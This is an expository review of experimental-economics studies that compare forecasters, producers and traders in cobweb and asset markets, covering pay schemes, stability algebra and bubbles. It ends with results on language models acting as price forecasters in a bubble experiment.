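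The producers took longer to settle, and their prices were less steady afterwards. In the working paper, the mean squared distance between price and equilibrium over the last 25 periods was between 1.1 and 2.2 in the markets of forecasters paid for accuracy and between 2.5 and 5.8 in the producers' markets. Noise alone accounts for about 1 of each figure.

Whether a market converges depends on how strict the test is. By a weak statistical test, which requires only that the price be drawn toward some long-run level, every market in the experiment converged, including the five where one person did both jobs and the price never settled. *Least Squares Learning?* (Bao, Dai and Duffy, 2024) reports a similar gap in a later cobweb experiment, in which people chose the two parameters of a forecasting formula and adjusted them over 50 periods. By a weak test, 97.8% of them converged, but the share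 whose forecasts came within 5% of the equilibrium was 55% in the version easiest to learn from and 10% and 18% in the other two.

### The same task with different pay

The producers differed from the accuracy-paid forecasters in both task and pay. After a referee pointed this out, Bao and colleagues added the version with profit-paid forecasters. These forecasters had the same task as the accuracy-paid ones, and the same computer turned their forecasts into production, but they received their firm's profit.

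The forecasters' pay was the same as the producers'. A forecast of f was in effect an order to produce f/6 units, so the two groups made the same choice in different units, except that the highest quantity allowed differed. A learning program would face the same problem in either role, apart from the scale of its output. The tasks may still feel different to people, because past prices suggest a natural forecast. Someone who repeats the latest price as a forecast automatically gets the best production level for that price, whereas a producer has to work out that the best quantity is one sixth of the price.

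Bao and colleagues report that when forecasters were paid by profit, prices converged very fast in the initial periods but fluctuated later, when some participants experimented with extreme forecasts. They conclude that the task determines how quickly the market first gets near equilibrium, and that whether it stays there depends on how participants are paid.

The counts of 4, 31 and 33 only partly support the conclusion about task and early speed. One market settled by period 4 and stayed settled, but the other two were still leaving the band around equilibrium as late as periods 30 and 32. The evidence that those two came near equilibrium early is the average price across all three markets, which can be close to equilibrium even when one market's price is too high and another's is too low.

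The evidence about later wandering is better. Forecasts varied significantly more among the profit-paid forecasters than in any other version with forecasts. Yet an adaptive rule described the forecasts of 15 of these 18 people, a higher share than among the accuracy-paid forecasters. A few people who experiment with their forecasts can disturb a market. If five people forecast 31 and the sixth forecasts 62, the price falls by about 5, to the edge of the band. One such forecast in period 30 can change a market's convergence count from a low number to 31.

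Assenza and colleagues describe the result for profit-paid forecasters as lying between the other two groups, and infer that task and pay matter about equally. For convergence times this is wrong, because the median of 31 is above the producers' 13 as well as the accuracy-paid forecasters' 3. For earnings it is right. Bao and colleagues calculated what each group would have earned under both pay schemes, treating a producer's quantity as a forecast six times as large. The reported profit figures include the flat 1,200 points, which would give even a firm that produced nothing 94% of the equilibrium pay. Without the flat part, the comparison is much sharper:

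| Group | Accuracy pay, as a share of equilibrium | Profit, as a share of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters paid by accuracy | 87% | 98% |
| Forecasters paid by profit | 69% | 89% |
| Producers paid by profit | 59% | 79% |

The people paid for accuracy therefore generated the most profit, although they received none of it.

These comparisons rest on few markets. The forecasters paid for accuracy formed four markets in 2011, and those paid for profit formed three in November 2012, each group in a single session. Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in convergence time between the two groups, and they note that the small number of markets may be the reason. Even if every market in either group had converged faster than every market in the other, an exact rank test would not have found the difference significant at the usual 5% level. With four markets against three, a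 split that complete would occur by chance 2 times in 35, or 5.7% of the time.

*Are Sunspots Learnable?* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2018) reports a second experiment that also varied the pay and kept the forecasting task, this time with positive feedback. In each group, six people forecast how many workers the other firms would hire, and a computer hired the best number given each forecast. Firms were more productive when the others hired more, so there were two stable equilibria, at 6.25 and 16 workers. In each period, participants saw a random public announcement that either high or low employment was forecast. Participants in six groups earned their firm's profit, and those in six others earned points for accuracy.

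When the announcement was "high", 62% of forecasts in the accuracy-paid groups were close to the high equilibrium, compared with 29% in the profit-paid groups. When it was "low", 70% and 33% were close to the low equilibrium. But the method of payment made less difference to where the groups ended up. Five of the six accuracy-paid groups and four of the six profit-paid groups followed the announcements to the end, while the rest drifted to a single equilibrium. Arifovic and colleagues attribute the inaccurate forecasts partly to a flat profit function. In their market, the computer hired 6.25 workers for every forecast below 11.5, so a forecast of 2 earned a firm the same profit as a forecast of 6.

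### How little an error costs

The profit function in the cobweb market is not completely flat, but it is close. A profit-paid forecaster who submits f produces f/6 units and earns

p × f/6 − 3 × (f/6)² = p²/12 − (f − p)²/12

For a given price, the first term is the highest profit available and the second is the penalty for a wrong forecast. Both pay schemes therefore penalize the squared error, one at a rate of 1300/49 and the other at 1/12. The first rate is about 318 times the second.

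| Forecast error | Points lost under accuracy pay | Points lost under profit pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.5 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 239 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 663 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 1,300 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 1,300 | 75 |

An error of 5 costs about a quarter of a euro under accuracy pay and less than a tenth of a cent under profit pay. Bold experiments also cost little under profit pay. If the other five firms are at equilibrium and one participant forecasts 60 as an experiment, the price falls to about 26. That participant loses 118 points, or 4.5 cents, under profit pay, compared with the whole period's earnings, about 49 cents, under accuracy pay.

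The experiment therefore changed how sharply pay varied with performance as well as what it rewarded. Bao and colleagues attribute some profit-paid forecasters' erratic behavior to the flatter profit pay. A version that paid for accuracy at 1/318 of the usual rate, plus a larger flat fee, would show whether the flatter pay alone was responsible. Without that test, the later erratic behavior can't be attributed to the profit incentive itself.

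With the price held fixed, the derivative of accuracy pay is 53 × (p − f) and that of profit pay is (p − f)/6, where p is the latest price and f is the forecast. Both move the forecast toward the latest price, so a profit learner that ignores its own influence on the price moves in the same direction as an agent trained on prediction error. The accuracy derivative is 318 times larger, but engineers could make up for this by raising the profit learner's learning rate.

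Suppose an agent learns only from its reward and never sees the direction of its error. If it is rewarded for profit, a forecast that is off by 5 lowers its average reward by 2 points, while random price movements shift the reward by 5 or 6 points each period. If it is rewarded for accuracy, the same error lowers its average reward by about 660 points, against random variation of about 260. Relative to the random variation, the error's effect is roughly seven times larger under the accuracy reward, whatever the learning rate. An agent trained to predict avoids this problem because it can compare each forecast with the new price and see both the size and direction of its error.

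### What firms that knew the market would do

So far the calculation has treated the price as given. With only six firms, each one has some influence on the price, and a firm that accounts for this should produce less than f/6. The best quantity depends on whether the firm counts only its own losses from a lower price or the other firms' losses too.

A price-taking firm ignores its influence and produces until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for:

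p = 6q

At a Nash equilibrium, each firm also counts the fact that one more unit lowers the price by 20/21 on all q units it sells:

p = 6q + (20/21) × q

If the six firms collude to earn the most in total, each counts the lower price on everything that all six sell:

p = 6q + (20/21) × 6q

Combining each condition with the price law p = (20/21)(63 − 6q) gives the outcomes below. The third column is the forecast that would make the computer produce that quantity.

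| Behaviour | Units per firm | Forecast submitted | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-taking | 5.12 | 30.7 | 30.7 | 78.7 |
| Nash equilibrium | 4.74 | 28.4 | 32.9 | 88.7 |
| Collusion | 3.44 | 20.7 | 40.3 | 103.3 |

Agents trained on prediction error would settle at 30.7, where their error is zero. Where agents trained on profit would settle depends on how the training assigns credit. If each firm learns from its own profit and accounts for its own influence, the group should settle at 32.9. If all six learn from their total profit, as copies of one model might, they should settle at 40.3.

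Forecasters paid by profit who understood the market would also have a reason to submit false forecasts. At the Nash equilibrium, they forecast 28.4 while the price is 32.9. Even when every other firm forecasts 30.73, a single firm gains 1.3 points by forecasting 5 too low, because the price rises, and loses 6.8 points by forecasting 5 too high.

The participants did not exploit this influence. The working paper's estimates of the long-run price in the seven producer markets range from 29.1 to 31.6, and none differs significantly from 30.73. They average 30.4, with a standard error of about 0.35 across markets, which is well below the Nash price of 32.9. The estimates for the four markets with accuracy-paid forecasters lie between 30.7 and 30.9, and all three markets with profit-paid forecasters were also statistically consistent with 30.73. In this experiment, profit pay did not noticeably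 change the long-run price, but the markets with profit pay converged more slowly and less steadily.

The design made it hard for producers to discover their market power. They had a table of their earnings at each combination of price and quantity. A producer who picked a likely price and looked up the best quantity would arrive at one sixth of that price, which is the price-taking answer. The table holds the price fixed, much as a stop-gradient does, and participants had no formula for working out their influence on it. Bao and colleagues deliberately gave producers this much information because Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1999) had given firms similar information and found outcomes very close to price-taking.

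The potential gains were also tiny. If the other five firms produce 5.12 units each, the best reply is 4.5 units, which earns an extra 1.5 points per period, or 3 cents over the whole experiment. Random price movements shift profit by about 5 points per period, so a producer comparing average earnings would need around 80 periods at each quantity to notice the difference, even if the rivals never changed theirs. The experiment lasted only 50 periods. Full collusion would have earned each firm 47 cents more than price-taking in that time, but participants couldn't communicate or see what the others produced.

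Assenza and colleagues had expected prices to stay closer to the rational expectations equilibrium under accuracy pay, partly because firms paid by profit can earn more by colluding. Here that incentive was too weak and too hard to detect to explain the producers' slower convergence, and prices in their markets did not drift up toward 32.9. A program that plays for millions of periods could detect a gain of 1.5 points, so these results are weak evidence of where profit-trained programs would settle. Some pricing programs learn to keep prices above the Nash level.

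### Two jobs, two people and a computer

Markets were slowest when one person both forecast the price and chose the quantity, even though thinking about the price might be expected to improve the production decision. Economic theory usually assumes that a firm does both. The estimated long-run prices in these markets ranged from 23.0 to 35.3, and only two of the seven markets were statistically consistent with 30.73.

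Many participants did not act on their own forecasts. Their quantities differed from one sixth of their latest forecast by 1.74 units on average, and only 17 of the 42 people averaged within half a unit of that amount over the whole run. In the teams, where the producer received a partner's forecast, the average gap was 0.58 units, and 25 of the 36 teams came within half a unit.

The working paper also estimates how producers turned forecasts into quantities, for those whose behaviour fitted a simple rule. Among those with both jobs, 4 of 13 produced a roughly constant amount whatever they forecast, and only 2 followed the one-sixth rule. In the teams, 1 of 18 produced a constant amount and 9 followed the one-sixth rule.

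A single firm that always produces the same quantity can keep a whole market away from equilibrium. If one firm always makes 15 units and the other five respond perfectly as price-takers, the price settles at about 25.5. Bao and colleagues saw something similar in two of these markets, where one participant kept producing very large quantities and the others responded with low forecasts and low output.

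The pay formula can't explain the gap between the teams and the people with both jobs, because each group was paid half for accuracy and half for profit. Bao and colleagues suspect mental overload. People with both jobs took 34 seconds per period, compared with 20 for accuracy-paid forecasters and 21 for producers. They also suggest that asking for a forecast may itself disturb the production decision. Hedging, in which people choose a quantity that would pay off if their forecast turned out wrong, seems unlikely because participants knew too little about the market to plan it. The teams also had the advantage of twelve people per market, compared with six for the others.

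The teams' results also suggest how much the computer contributes. Each team still had a dedicated forecaster, but a person chose the quantity instead of the computer. Their median convergence time was 11.5 periods, compared with 3 for the accuracy-paid forecasters. Part of that gap may come from the pay, since only half of a team's earnings depended on accuracy. Even so, much of the accuracy-paid forecasters' advantage over the producers may come from the computer, which never makes mistakes when turning a forecast into a quantity. The computer isn't enough to keep a market steady, because the profit-paid forecasters had the same one and two of their three markets still wandered.

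The same difficulty affects other comparisons of forecasting and deciding. In *Learning in a Complex World* (Hommes, Huber and colleagues, 2023), groups of seven spent 100 rounds in a simulated economy where the young save for old age. Some groups only forecast prices, and a computer chose their savings. Other groups forecast the return on savings and then chose how much to save. The economy could settle at a constant price or alternate between two prices, and the experimenters set the pay for savings so that alternating would make everyone better off. Some forecasting groups learned to alternate, but none of the saving groups did. The savers had two jobs as well as different pay, so they resemble the people with both jobs in the cobweb market more than its producers. Their failure to alternate may therefore come from the extra work as much as from the reward.

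## Traders in a market where high forecasts raise the price

Investors who expect a share price to rise buy the share, and their buying pushes the price up. This feedback is positive, unlike the negative feedback in the cobweb market. When most investors make the same forecast, it comes close to being true, even if the resulting price has little to do with what the share will pay its owner. An agent that learns from its forecast errors then gets only a weak signal that the whole group is wrong about the share's value, and an agent that learns from trading profit may do no better.

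### The same forecasting task with the sign reversed

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004) isolated the effect of the feedback's sign by changing it while keeping the task and the pay the same. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, an early account of the experiment, describes 78 people in 13 markets, six with negative feedback and seven with positive. With negative feedback, prices swung widely at first but in most markets settled near the equilibrium of 60 well before the tenth period. With positive feedback, the six people in a market agreed with each other almost at once, usually after a single period, but the price they agreed on drifted slowly above and below 60. In two of these seven markets, it was unclear whether the price would ever settle.

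Forecasters earned close to the maximum under both positive and negative feedback. Suppose all six forecast 70. Under the negative price law the price is 50.5, so each forecast is off by 19.5. Under the positive law the price is 69.5, so each forecast is off by 0.5. The forecasts are equally far from equilibrium in both cases, but the error is about forty times smaller under positive feedback.

Small errors explain why the price was slow to return to 60, but not why it went past 60. People who only adjusted their forecasts toward the latest price would have approached 60 from one side. Overshooting requires something like a trend-following rule, which forecasts the latest price plus some multiple of the latest price change.

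### One market, two tasks

*Bubble formation and (in)efficient markets in learning-to-forecast and optimise experiments* (Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz, 2017) compares forecasters with traders under positive feedback. The experiment put 144 people into 24 markets of six, and each market ran for 50 periods. The market has one share, which pays a dividend of 3.3 each period, and a safe bond that pays 5% interest. At a constant price, the share returns as much as the bond if the dividend is 5% of that price, so the share's fundamental price is 3.3/0.05 = 66. This is also the rational expectations equilibrium. Participants knew the dividend and the interest rate, but nobody told them the fundamental price or the price formula. All they knew about the formula was that higher forecasts, or more buying, would raise the price.

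In eight of the markets, people forecast the next price and earned points for accuracy. The price followed

next price = 66 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 66) + noise

In another eight, people chose how many shares to hold for one period, anywhere from −5 to 5, where a negative number is a bet that the share will do worse than the bond. They earned points for trading profit, and the price followed

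next price = price + (20/21) × (sum of the six holdings) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both. The two laws look different, but they are equivalent if traders make the best use of their forecasts. A share's return is what it brings in beyond what the same money would have earned in the bond:

return = next price + 3.3 − 1.05 × price

A trader who holds z shares receives 800 + 40 × (z × return − 3z²) points, where 3z² is a charge for risk. If the trader takes the price as given, the best holding is one sixth of the expected return. Someone who forecasts a price of f should therefore hold

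z = (f + 3.3 − 1.05 × price) / 6

If all six people do this, their holdings add up to the average forecast plus 3.3 minus 1.05 × price. Multiplying this sum by 20/21 turns 1.05 × price into the price, which cancels the price at the start of the traders' law. That leaves (20/21) × (average forecast + 3.3), which is the forecasters' law written another way. In the forecasting markets, a computer did this calculation and traded for the participants.

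In the last eight markets, each participant both forecast and traded. Only the holdings affected the price. A coin toss at the end decided whether participants received their accuracy points or their trading points.

### How far prices strayed

Bao and colleagues measured how far the price was from 66 in each period, as a percentage of 66, and averaged this over the 50 periods.

| Participants' task | Average distance from 66 | Median market | Range across markets | Average with sign |
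|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 9.5% | 8.2% | 4.2% to 18.0% | −3.0% |
| Trade | 24.7% | 24.6% | 16.6% to 34.5% | +1.4% |
| Both | 36.0% | 27.6% | 7.3% to 120.7% | +16.1% |

The traders' prices were too low as often as they were too high, so their signed average is close to zero even though their swings were large. A rank-sum test, which uses only the order of the markets, gives p = 0.002 when comparing forecasters with traders. For forecasters against people with both jobs, the paper prints p = 0.003, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.027. The traders and the people with both jobs did not differ significantly (p = 0.753). The two groups' averages look different mainly because of one market with people doing both jobs, where the price reached 225, almost three and a half times the fundamental price, then crashed and boomed again. Without that market, the average for people with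 both jobs would be 23.9%, slightly below the traders' figure.

None of the 24 markets settled reliably at 66. Even among the forecasters, the average price over the last 40 periods differed significantly from 66 in every market.

The people with both jobs stated a forecast before they traded, so Bao and colleagues could check whether each person's holdings were one sixth of the return that the forecast implied. The holdings of 37 of the 48 people were not. Some people bet on a fall while forecasting a strongly positive return, and others did the reverse. Participants had a calculator that converted a price forecast into a return, and a table that listed the points for each combination of return and holding, so they could have looked up the best choice.

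In two markets, the price settled at the wrong level, near 40 for one group of traders and near 50 for one group with both jobs. At a steady price of 40, the dividend is worth more than the interest, so each trader should hold about 0.2 shares, but the average holding was close to zero. Bao and colleagues suggest that some people overlooked the dividend and thought buying was profitable only if the price rose, or that they were pessimistic.

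This could not have happened in a forecasting market. If all six people there forecast 40, the computer takes the dividend into account, buys a little, and moves the price to 41.2. The computer closes about 5% of the gap each period even if the forecasters only repeat the latest price, whereas traders have to close it themselves.

### Chasing the last return

To explain the difference between forecasters and traders, Bao and colleagues fitted a simple rule to each person's choices over the last 40 periods. For forecasters, the rule was

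next forecast = α × last price + β × own last forecast + γ × last price change

The average weights were α = 0.45, β = 0.56 and γ close to 0.4. For traders, it was

next holding = χ × own last holding + φ × last return

with averages of χ = 0.07 and φ = 0.09. A forecasting rule also implies a trading rule, because the computer turns each forecast into a holding. The forecasters' implied φ averaged −0.03. Traders therefore bought after good returns, while the computers that traded for the forecasters on average leaned slightly the other way.

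How much return-chasing can a market bear? Let x(t) be the price minus 66. The last return is then x(t) − 1.05x(t−1). If all six traders hold φ times the last return, the traders' price law gives, apart from noise,

x(t+1) = x(t) + (20/21) × 6φ × [x(t) − 1.05x(t−1)]

= (1 + 40φ/7)x(t) − 6φx(t−1)

The solution has two parts, and each part grows or shrinks by a constant factor every period. The product of the two factors is 6φ. Once φ reaches 1/6, the product reaches 1, so the two parts can't both shrink and the price no longer converges.

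| φ | What happens to a deviation from 66 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | It eventually shrinks by about 2% per period |
| 0.09 | It eventually shrinks by about 6% per period |
| 0.13 | It overshoots, but each swing is less than a tenth of the previous one |
| 1/6 | It swings forever, with about 29 periods to a cycle |
| 0.20 | It swings, and the swings grow by about 10% per period |

One sixth is also the holding per unit of return that a price-taking trader should choose, so a trader who expects the last return to repeat and optimises perfectly will set φ to 1/6. If all six traders do this, the market never settles, even though that expectation is their only mistake.

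The same limit holds for forecasters. If they all follow the trend in the same way, each forecasting the latest price plus γ times the latest price change, the market stops converging at exactly γ = 1.05. This is the value a forecaster uses when expecting the last return to repeat. A forecaster who expects the last price change to repeat uses γ = 1, just inside the limit.

If traders also repeat a fraction χ of their last holding, the stability limit becomes χ + 6φ = 1. The average trader's total is 0.07 + 0.54 = 0.61. The corresponding figure for forecasters is 20γ/21, or about 0.38. Both groups are stable, but the traders are closer to the limit.

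Bao and colleagues attribute the greater steadiness of the forecasters' markets to forecasters giving more weight to their own previous decision and extrapolating less. The algebra supports the second reason better than the first. Without noise, a group of forecasters can anchor on its last forecast or on the last price with little difference, because the two are nearly equal under this price law. For traders, a larger χ brings the market closer to the limit, so repeating the last holding makes swings more likely if φ stays the same.

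Anchoring on one's own forecast reduces the reaction to noise. If a random shock raises the price by 1, the average forecaster raises the next forecast by 0.85. In the markets where people did both jobs, the average weights were 0.84 on the last price and 0.06 on the last forecast, and the same shock raised the next forecast by about 1.24.

By a rough calculation, if all six people in a market used the average rule, noise alone would keep the price about 3.5% from 66 in a forecasting market and about 8.6% from it in a trading market. The ratio between these distances is close to the ratio in the experiment, but each is only about a third of the observed distance. The averages understate how strongly some traders responded to returns, because only 33 of the 48 traders had a return term in their rule. Among those 33, the average φ was about 0.13.

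The fitted rules alone can't establish what caused the swings. When a market already trends, following the trend works well for both forecasting and trading, so people may have learned to chase returns from the large swings as much as they caused the swings by chasing returns.

### Simulated forecasters and traders

*Traders, forecasters and financial instability* (Makarewicz, 2019) simulates the market of Bao and colleagues, giving forecasters and traders the same learning procedure and starting them without a history. Each of six agents has 20 candidate rules of the kinds that had fitted people's choices. After every period, a genetic algorithm copies the rules that would have done best in that period, swaps parts between them, makes random changes, and keeps a changed rule only if it beats the one it came from. The algorithm scores forecasting rules by their squared error and trading rules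 by the squared distance between their holding and the best holding for the return that occurred.

Both scores hold the observed price fixed, like a stop-gradient, but in 1,000 simulated runs of each type, the traders produced much larger swings than the forecasters. The forecasters' typical rule had γ of about 0.75. Traders who did not forecast typically learned χ = −0.19 and φ = 0.175, a total of 0.86, which is close to the limit of 1.

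Prices were most volatile in markets where agents learned a forecasting rule and a trading rule separately and then combined them. In the median run of these markets, the price peaked at about 234 in the first bubble and about 187 in the second. Makarewicz also mixed forecasters and traders in one market and found that once there were enough traders, agents switched to rules that extrapolated more aggressively.

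The result depends on the range of rules that each type of agent could try. The algorithm drew the first rules evenly from ranges that covered the human estimates. For forecasters, γ could go up to 1.1, just past its limit of 1.05. For traders who did not forecast, φ could go up to 0.3, almost twice its limit, and χ could go up to 1. The average starting rule for forecasters had a figure of about 0.52, well inside the stable region, while the average for these traders was 1.15, which is outside it. The simulation shows that error-driven learning doesn't remove such instability within 50 periods, and that a group can learn to chase trends without any reward for moving the price. It is weaker evidence that the trading score alone makes agents bolder than the forecasting score does.

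### What else differed between forecasters and traders

The human traders had a different task from the forecasters, different pay, and no computer to act for them. The pay also differed in steepness. If a trader holds one sixth of the return implied by a forecast, the trading pay comes to

800 + (10/3) × return² − (10/3) × (forecast error)²

As in the cobweb market, the last term is the penalty for a wrong forecast. Forecasters lost 1300/49, or about 26.5, points for each unit of squared error, about eight times as much as traders. An error of 5 cost a forecaster 22 cents and a trader less than 3 cents. This difference in penalties is much smaller than in the cobweb experiment, but the weaker penalty might still have made traders more careless. Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz did not run a version with forecasters paid by profit, so it is unknown how much of the 15-point gap between forecasters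 and traders comes from the pay.

To test whether trading is simply harder than forecasting, the study used decision time as a measure of mental effort. Participants who did both tasks took significantly longer to decide than the others, but those who only traded took no longer than those who only forecast. Effort may therefore help explain the unstable markets in the group that did both, but it doesn't explain why traders did worse than forecasters.

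Another of their explanations is that a trader can do well by predicting only the direction of a price change, while a forecaster must also get its size right. Suppose the price is 66 and a trader who expects it to rise by 6 holds one share. The trader gets 920 points if the price rises by 6 and 1,160 if it rises by 12. A forecaster with the same belief gets 1,300 points in the first case and 345 in the second. Two shares would have earned the trader 1,280 points when the price rose by 12, but even with one share the trader earns more than if the expectation had been correct. A program that reinforced whatever had just earned a lot would therefore tend to buy in a rising market, whereas a program trained on forecast error would be penalized heavily for the same belief.

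They also point out that a forecaster can compare each forecast with the price that followed and keep an anchor that has worked. A trader has no market quantity to compare a holding with and has to judge it by recent prices and returns. This fits the estimated weights, which are 0.56 on a forecaster's last forecast and 0.07 on a trader's last holding. But part of the gap between the weights comes from the market itself, since forecasts stay close to a slowly moving price while the best holding changes from period to period.

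The lack of a computer trader may matter more than any of these. People with both jobs extrapolated trends in their forecasts about as strongly as the pure forecasters did, with an average γ near 0.4 in both groups. If a computer had traded on those forecasts, the market would have been about as far from the stability limit as the forecasters' markets were. The extra swings therefore probably arose largely when people turned forecasts into holdings. People with both jobs also earned significantly less for forecast accuracy than the pure forecasters did, but a price that swings more is harder to forecast.

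### When a bubble is profitable

So far the traders have taken the price as given, but a trader who accounts for its own influence on the price has a reason to join a bubble. Suppose the price is 66 and each of the other five traders holds y shares. If this trader holds z shares, the return is (20/21) × (z + 5y). A price-taking trader who foresees this return correctly holds a number of shares equal to one sixth of it, so z ≈ 0.94y. Each price-taking trader therefore does best to hold slightly less than the others, and the group's holdings shrink toward zero.

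A trader who also counts the effect of its own purchase on the return chooses the z that maximises

(20/21) × (z + 5y) × z − 3z²

The best response is z = 1.16y, so each trader now wants to hold more than the others do, and any small amount of buying grows until everyone reaches the limit of five shares. If all six hold five shares when the price is 66, the price jumps to 94.6 and each earns about 3,500 points, compared with 800 for holding nothing. All six can gain at once because a computer takes the other side of every trade. Holding nothing is still a Nash equilibrium at a price of 66, but learning agents would leave it after the slightest disturbance.

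Accounting for their own influence on the price leaves agents in this market with no resting point, whereas in the cobweb market it would only have moved that point. A program trained on its own trading profit could learn to create bubbles deliberately if it had enough experience to detect its effect on the price.

The participants probably didn't do this. They knew neither the price formula nor the number of traders, and only some of their holdings reached the limits. Prices moved in gradual waves, as they would if people were chasing recent returns, and holdings within a market varied widely. But Bao and colleagues note that traders could earn more than the equilibrium pay by buying into a rising price, so people who had experienced a bubble had little reason to stop.

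### Bubbles without traders

Forecasters can produce large bubbles too. Prices in this experiment's forecasting markets were relatively stable partly because people forecast only one period ahead. In many other forecasting experiments, people forecast the price two periods ahead, and Bao and colleagues acknowledge that prices in those are much more volatile.

The trend-following rule shows why. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2018), in *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, used a market with a fundamental price of 125 and the law

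price = 125 + (1/1.04) × (average forecast of the following price − 125)

For this forecast, the latest price participants have seen is two periods older than the one they are forecasting. Someone who expects the last price change to repeat must add it twice, so γ = 2, above this market's limit of 1.04. If everyone forecasts this way, a deviation can grow by more than 80% per period until the experiment's limits on trading stop it. In the one-period market, someone with the same belief adds the change once, and the price still converges.

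Kopányi-Peuker and Weber tested whether experience would eliminate bubbles. Groups of six forecast prices in the same market three times, for 28, 32 and 26 periods. Other groups traded shares with each other for money in a market with the same dividends, interest rate and fundamental price. Some groups received no explicit information about the fundamental price, and others learned it during the experiment. Large bubbles appeared among forecasters and traders in every version. They did not disappear with repetition, and they started earlier in later rounds. Prices became slightly more accurate in the last round among traders with information about the fundamental price, but not among forecasters.

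The forecasters' markets boomed and crashed, whereas many of the traders' bubbles were flat, with the price staying too high. Which group produces larger price swings therefore depends on the experiment's design. Trading led to larger swings when forecasters looked one period ahead and a computer adjusted the price to demand, but to flatter bubbles when people traded directly with each other and forecasters looked two periods ahead.

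Longer runs seem to reduce bubbles more than fresh starts do. In *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024) ran forecasting markets for about 150 periods, three times the usual length. When people had plenty of time to decide, they produced the usual bubbles in the first 50 periods. Bubbles then became rarer and smaller, and prices tended toward the fundamental price, although bubbles occasionally returned. A 50-period experiment may therefore end while the group is still learning. The markets also included robot traders that traded on the fundamental price and became more active as the price moved away from it, but their share was only about 5% when the price was double the fundamental.

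Under strong time pressure, people in the same experiment forecast better. They used simpler rules, typically based only on the last price, so they reinforced trends less. Bubbles still formed later in some of these groups, perhaps because people had become fast enough to extrapolate. Anufriev and colleagues also cite earlier work in which bubbles appeared in forecasting groups of up to 100 people. A larger group reduces each person's influence on the price but doesn't weaken a trend that everyone follows.

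Weakening the feedback can make prices steadier. According to LSE Business Review (2017), bubbles disappeared from laboratory housing markets when the supply of houses responded strongly enough to prices, which adds negative feedback. Using a different share-market model, Evans, Hommes and colleagues show in *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?* that forecasts over longer horizons have less effect on today's price, so they predict steadier prices. This is compatible with the instability in two-period markets, where the forecast looks further ahead but moves the price as strongly as before.

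### Savers compared with forecasters

The savings experiment by Hommes and colleagues extended one in *Learning to Believe in Simple Equilibria in a Complex OLG Economy* (Arifovic, Hommes and Salle, 2016). In that earlier experiment, some groups forecast prices and others chose how much to save. The forecasters settled either at a constant price or in a pattern that alternated between two prices. The savers always moved toward the constant price, but their decisions varied more and their prices were more volatile. After practising with a fictitious group that was already alternating, some groups of savers produced a rough version of the alternating pattern.

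The savers in this experiment only had to save, so having two tasks can't explain their volatility. In the later experiment, where savers also had to forecast, all 20 forecasting groups converged. Their average distance from equilibrium over the last 25 rounds was between 0.1% and 5.6% in each version of the economy. The saving groups' distances were between 12% and 38%, and only 8 of the 16 groups kept their average price within 25% of the constant-price equilibrium.

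These results agree with those from the share market on which task gives steadier prices, but they are not a second test of positive feedback. In the economy of Hommes and colleagues, the price responds to forecasts along a curve whose slope at the constant-price equilibrium is between −1.3 and −1.9, depending on the version, so higher forecasts lower the price there. Forecasters who moved all the way to the latest price would overshoot and never settle at the equilibrium, while those who moved only part of the way could converge. The savers had trouble even though partial adjustment can work in their market. In the traders' market, the price keeps swinging even when traders optimise perfectly, if they believe the last return will repeat.

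## Language models as forecasters and as traders

Language models can replace people in these laboratory markets. Researchers give the model the participants' instructions, including the rule for pay, in its prompt. Each period they send it the latest prices, and it responds with a forecast or an order. Most of these experiments leave the model's weights unchanged, so they show how it responds to an incentive described in the prompt.

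### Fifteen models in one market

Cars Hommes and three colleagues reported the human version of one such experiment in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008). Six people in each market forecast a share price for 50 periods. The share paid an average dividend of 3 and the bank paid 5% interest, so the fundamental price was 3/0.05 = 60. Each price depended on the group's forecasts of the following one:

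price = (average forecast of the following price + 3) / 1.05

As in the markets of Kopányi-Peuker and Weber, participants had to forecast the price two periods after the latest one they had seen. The pay for accuracy followed the same formula as in the cobweb experiment, so a forecast that missed by 7 or more earned nothing. Participants knew the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula that set the price. The software rejected forecasts above 1,000, which capped the price at about 955.

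Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated this experiment with 15 language models over 188 runs. Each market contained six copies of one model. They count a run as a bubble if the price stays above 300, five times the fundamental price, for at least three periods. In the table below, a forecaster is biased if a regression test found systematic errors in its price forecasts.

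| Forecasters | Runs | Average price | Average peak | Runs with a bubble | Biased forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 430 | 913 | 100% | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 425 | 954 | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 255 | 919 | 100% | 75% |
| People (2008) | 6 | 204 | 790 | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 187 | 428 | 40% | 40% |
| o3 | 6 | 145 | 810 | 100% | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 76 | 95 | 0 | 100% |
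| OLMO-Instruct | 20 | 68 | 77 | 0 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 65 | 78 | 0 | 98% |
| R1-Qwen | 17 | 65 | 73 | 0 | 79% |
| R1-Llama | 19 | 61 | 67 | 0 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 60 | 66 | 0 | 81% |
| Gemma | 18 | 58 | 61 | 0 | 94% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 61 | 61 | 0 | 25% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 Mini and the two Gemini models stayed at or very near the fundamental price. Five models produced bubbles, four of them in every run. The other seven produced no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. GPT-4.1 is one of these seven because its price kept moving above and below 60, even though its average price was exactly right.

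Five of the six human groups produced a bubble. Qwen3-14B's bubbles were closest to theirs in size but not in shape. Its prices took about 7 periods to peak and 9 to fall to half the peak, compared with about 16 and 3 for the human groups.

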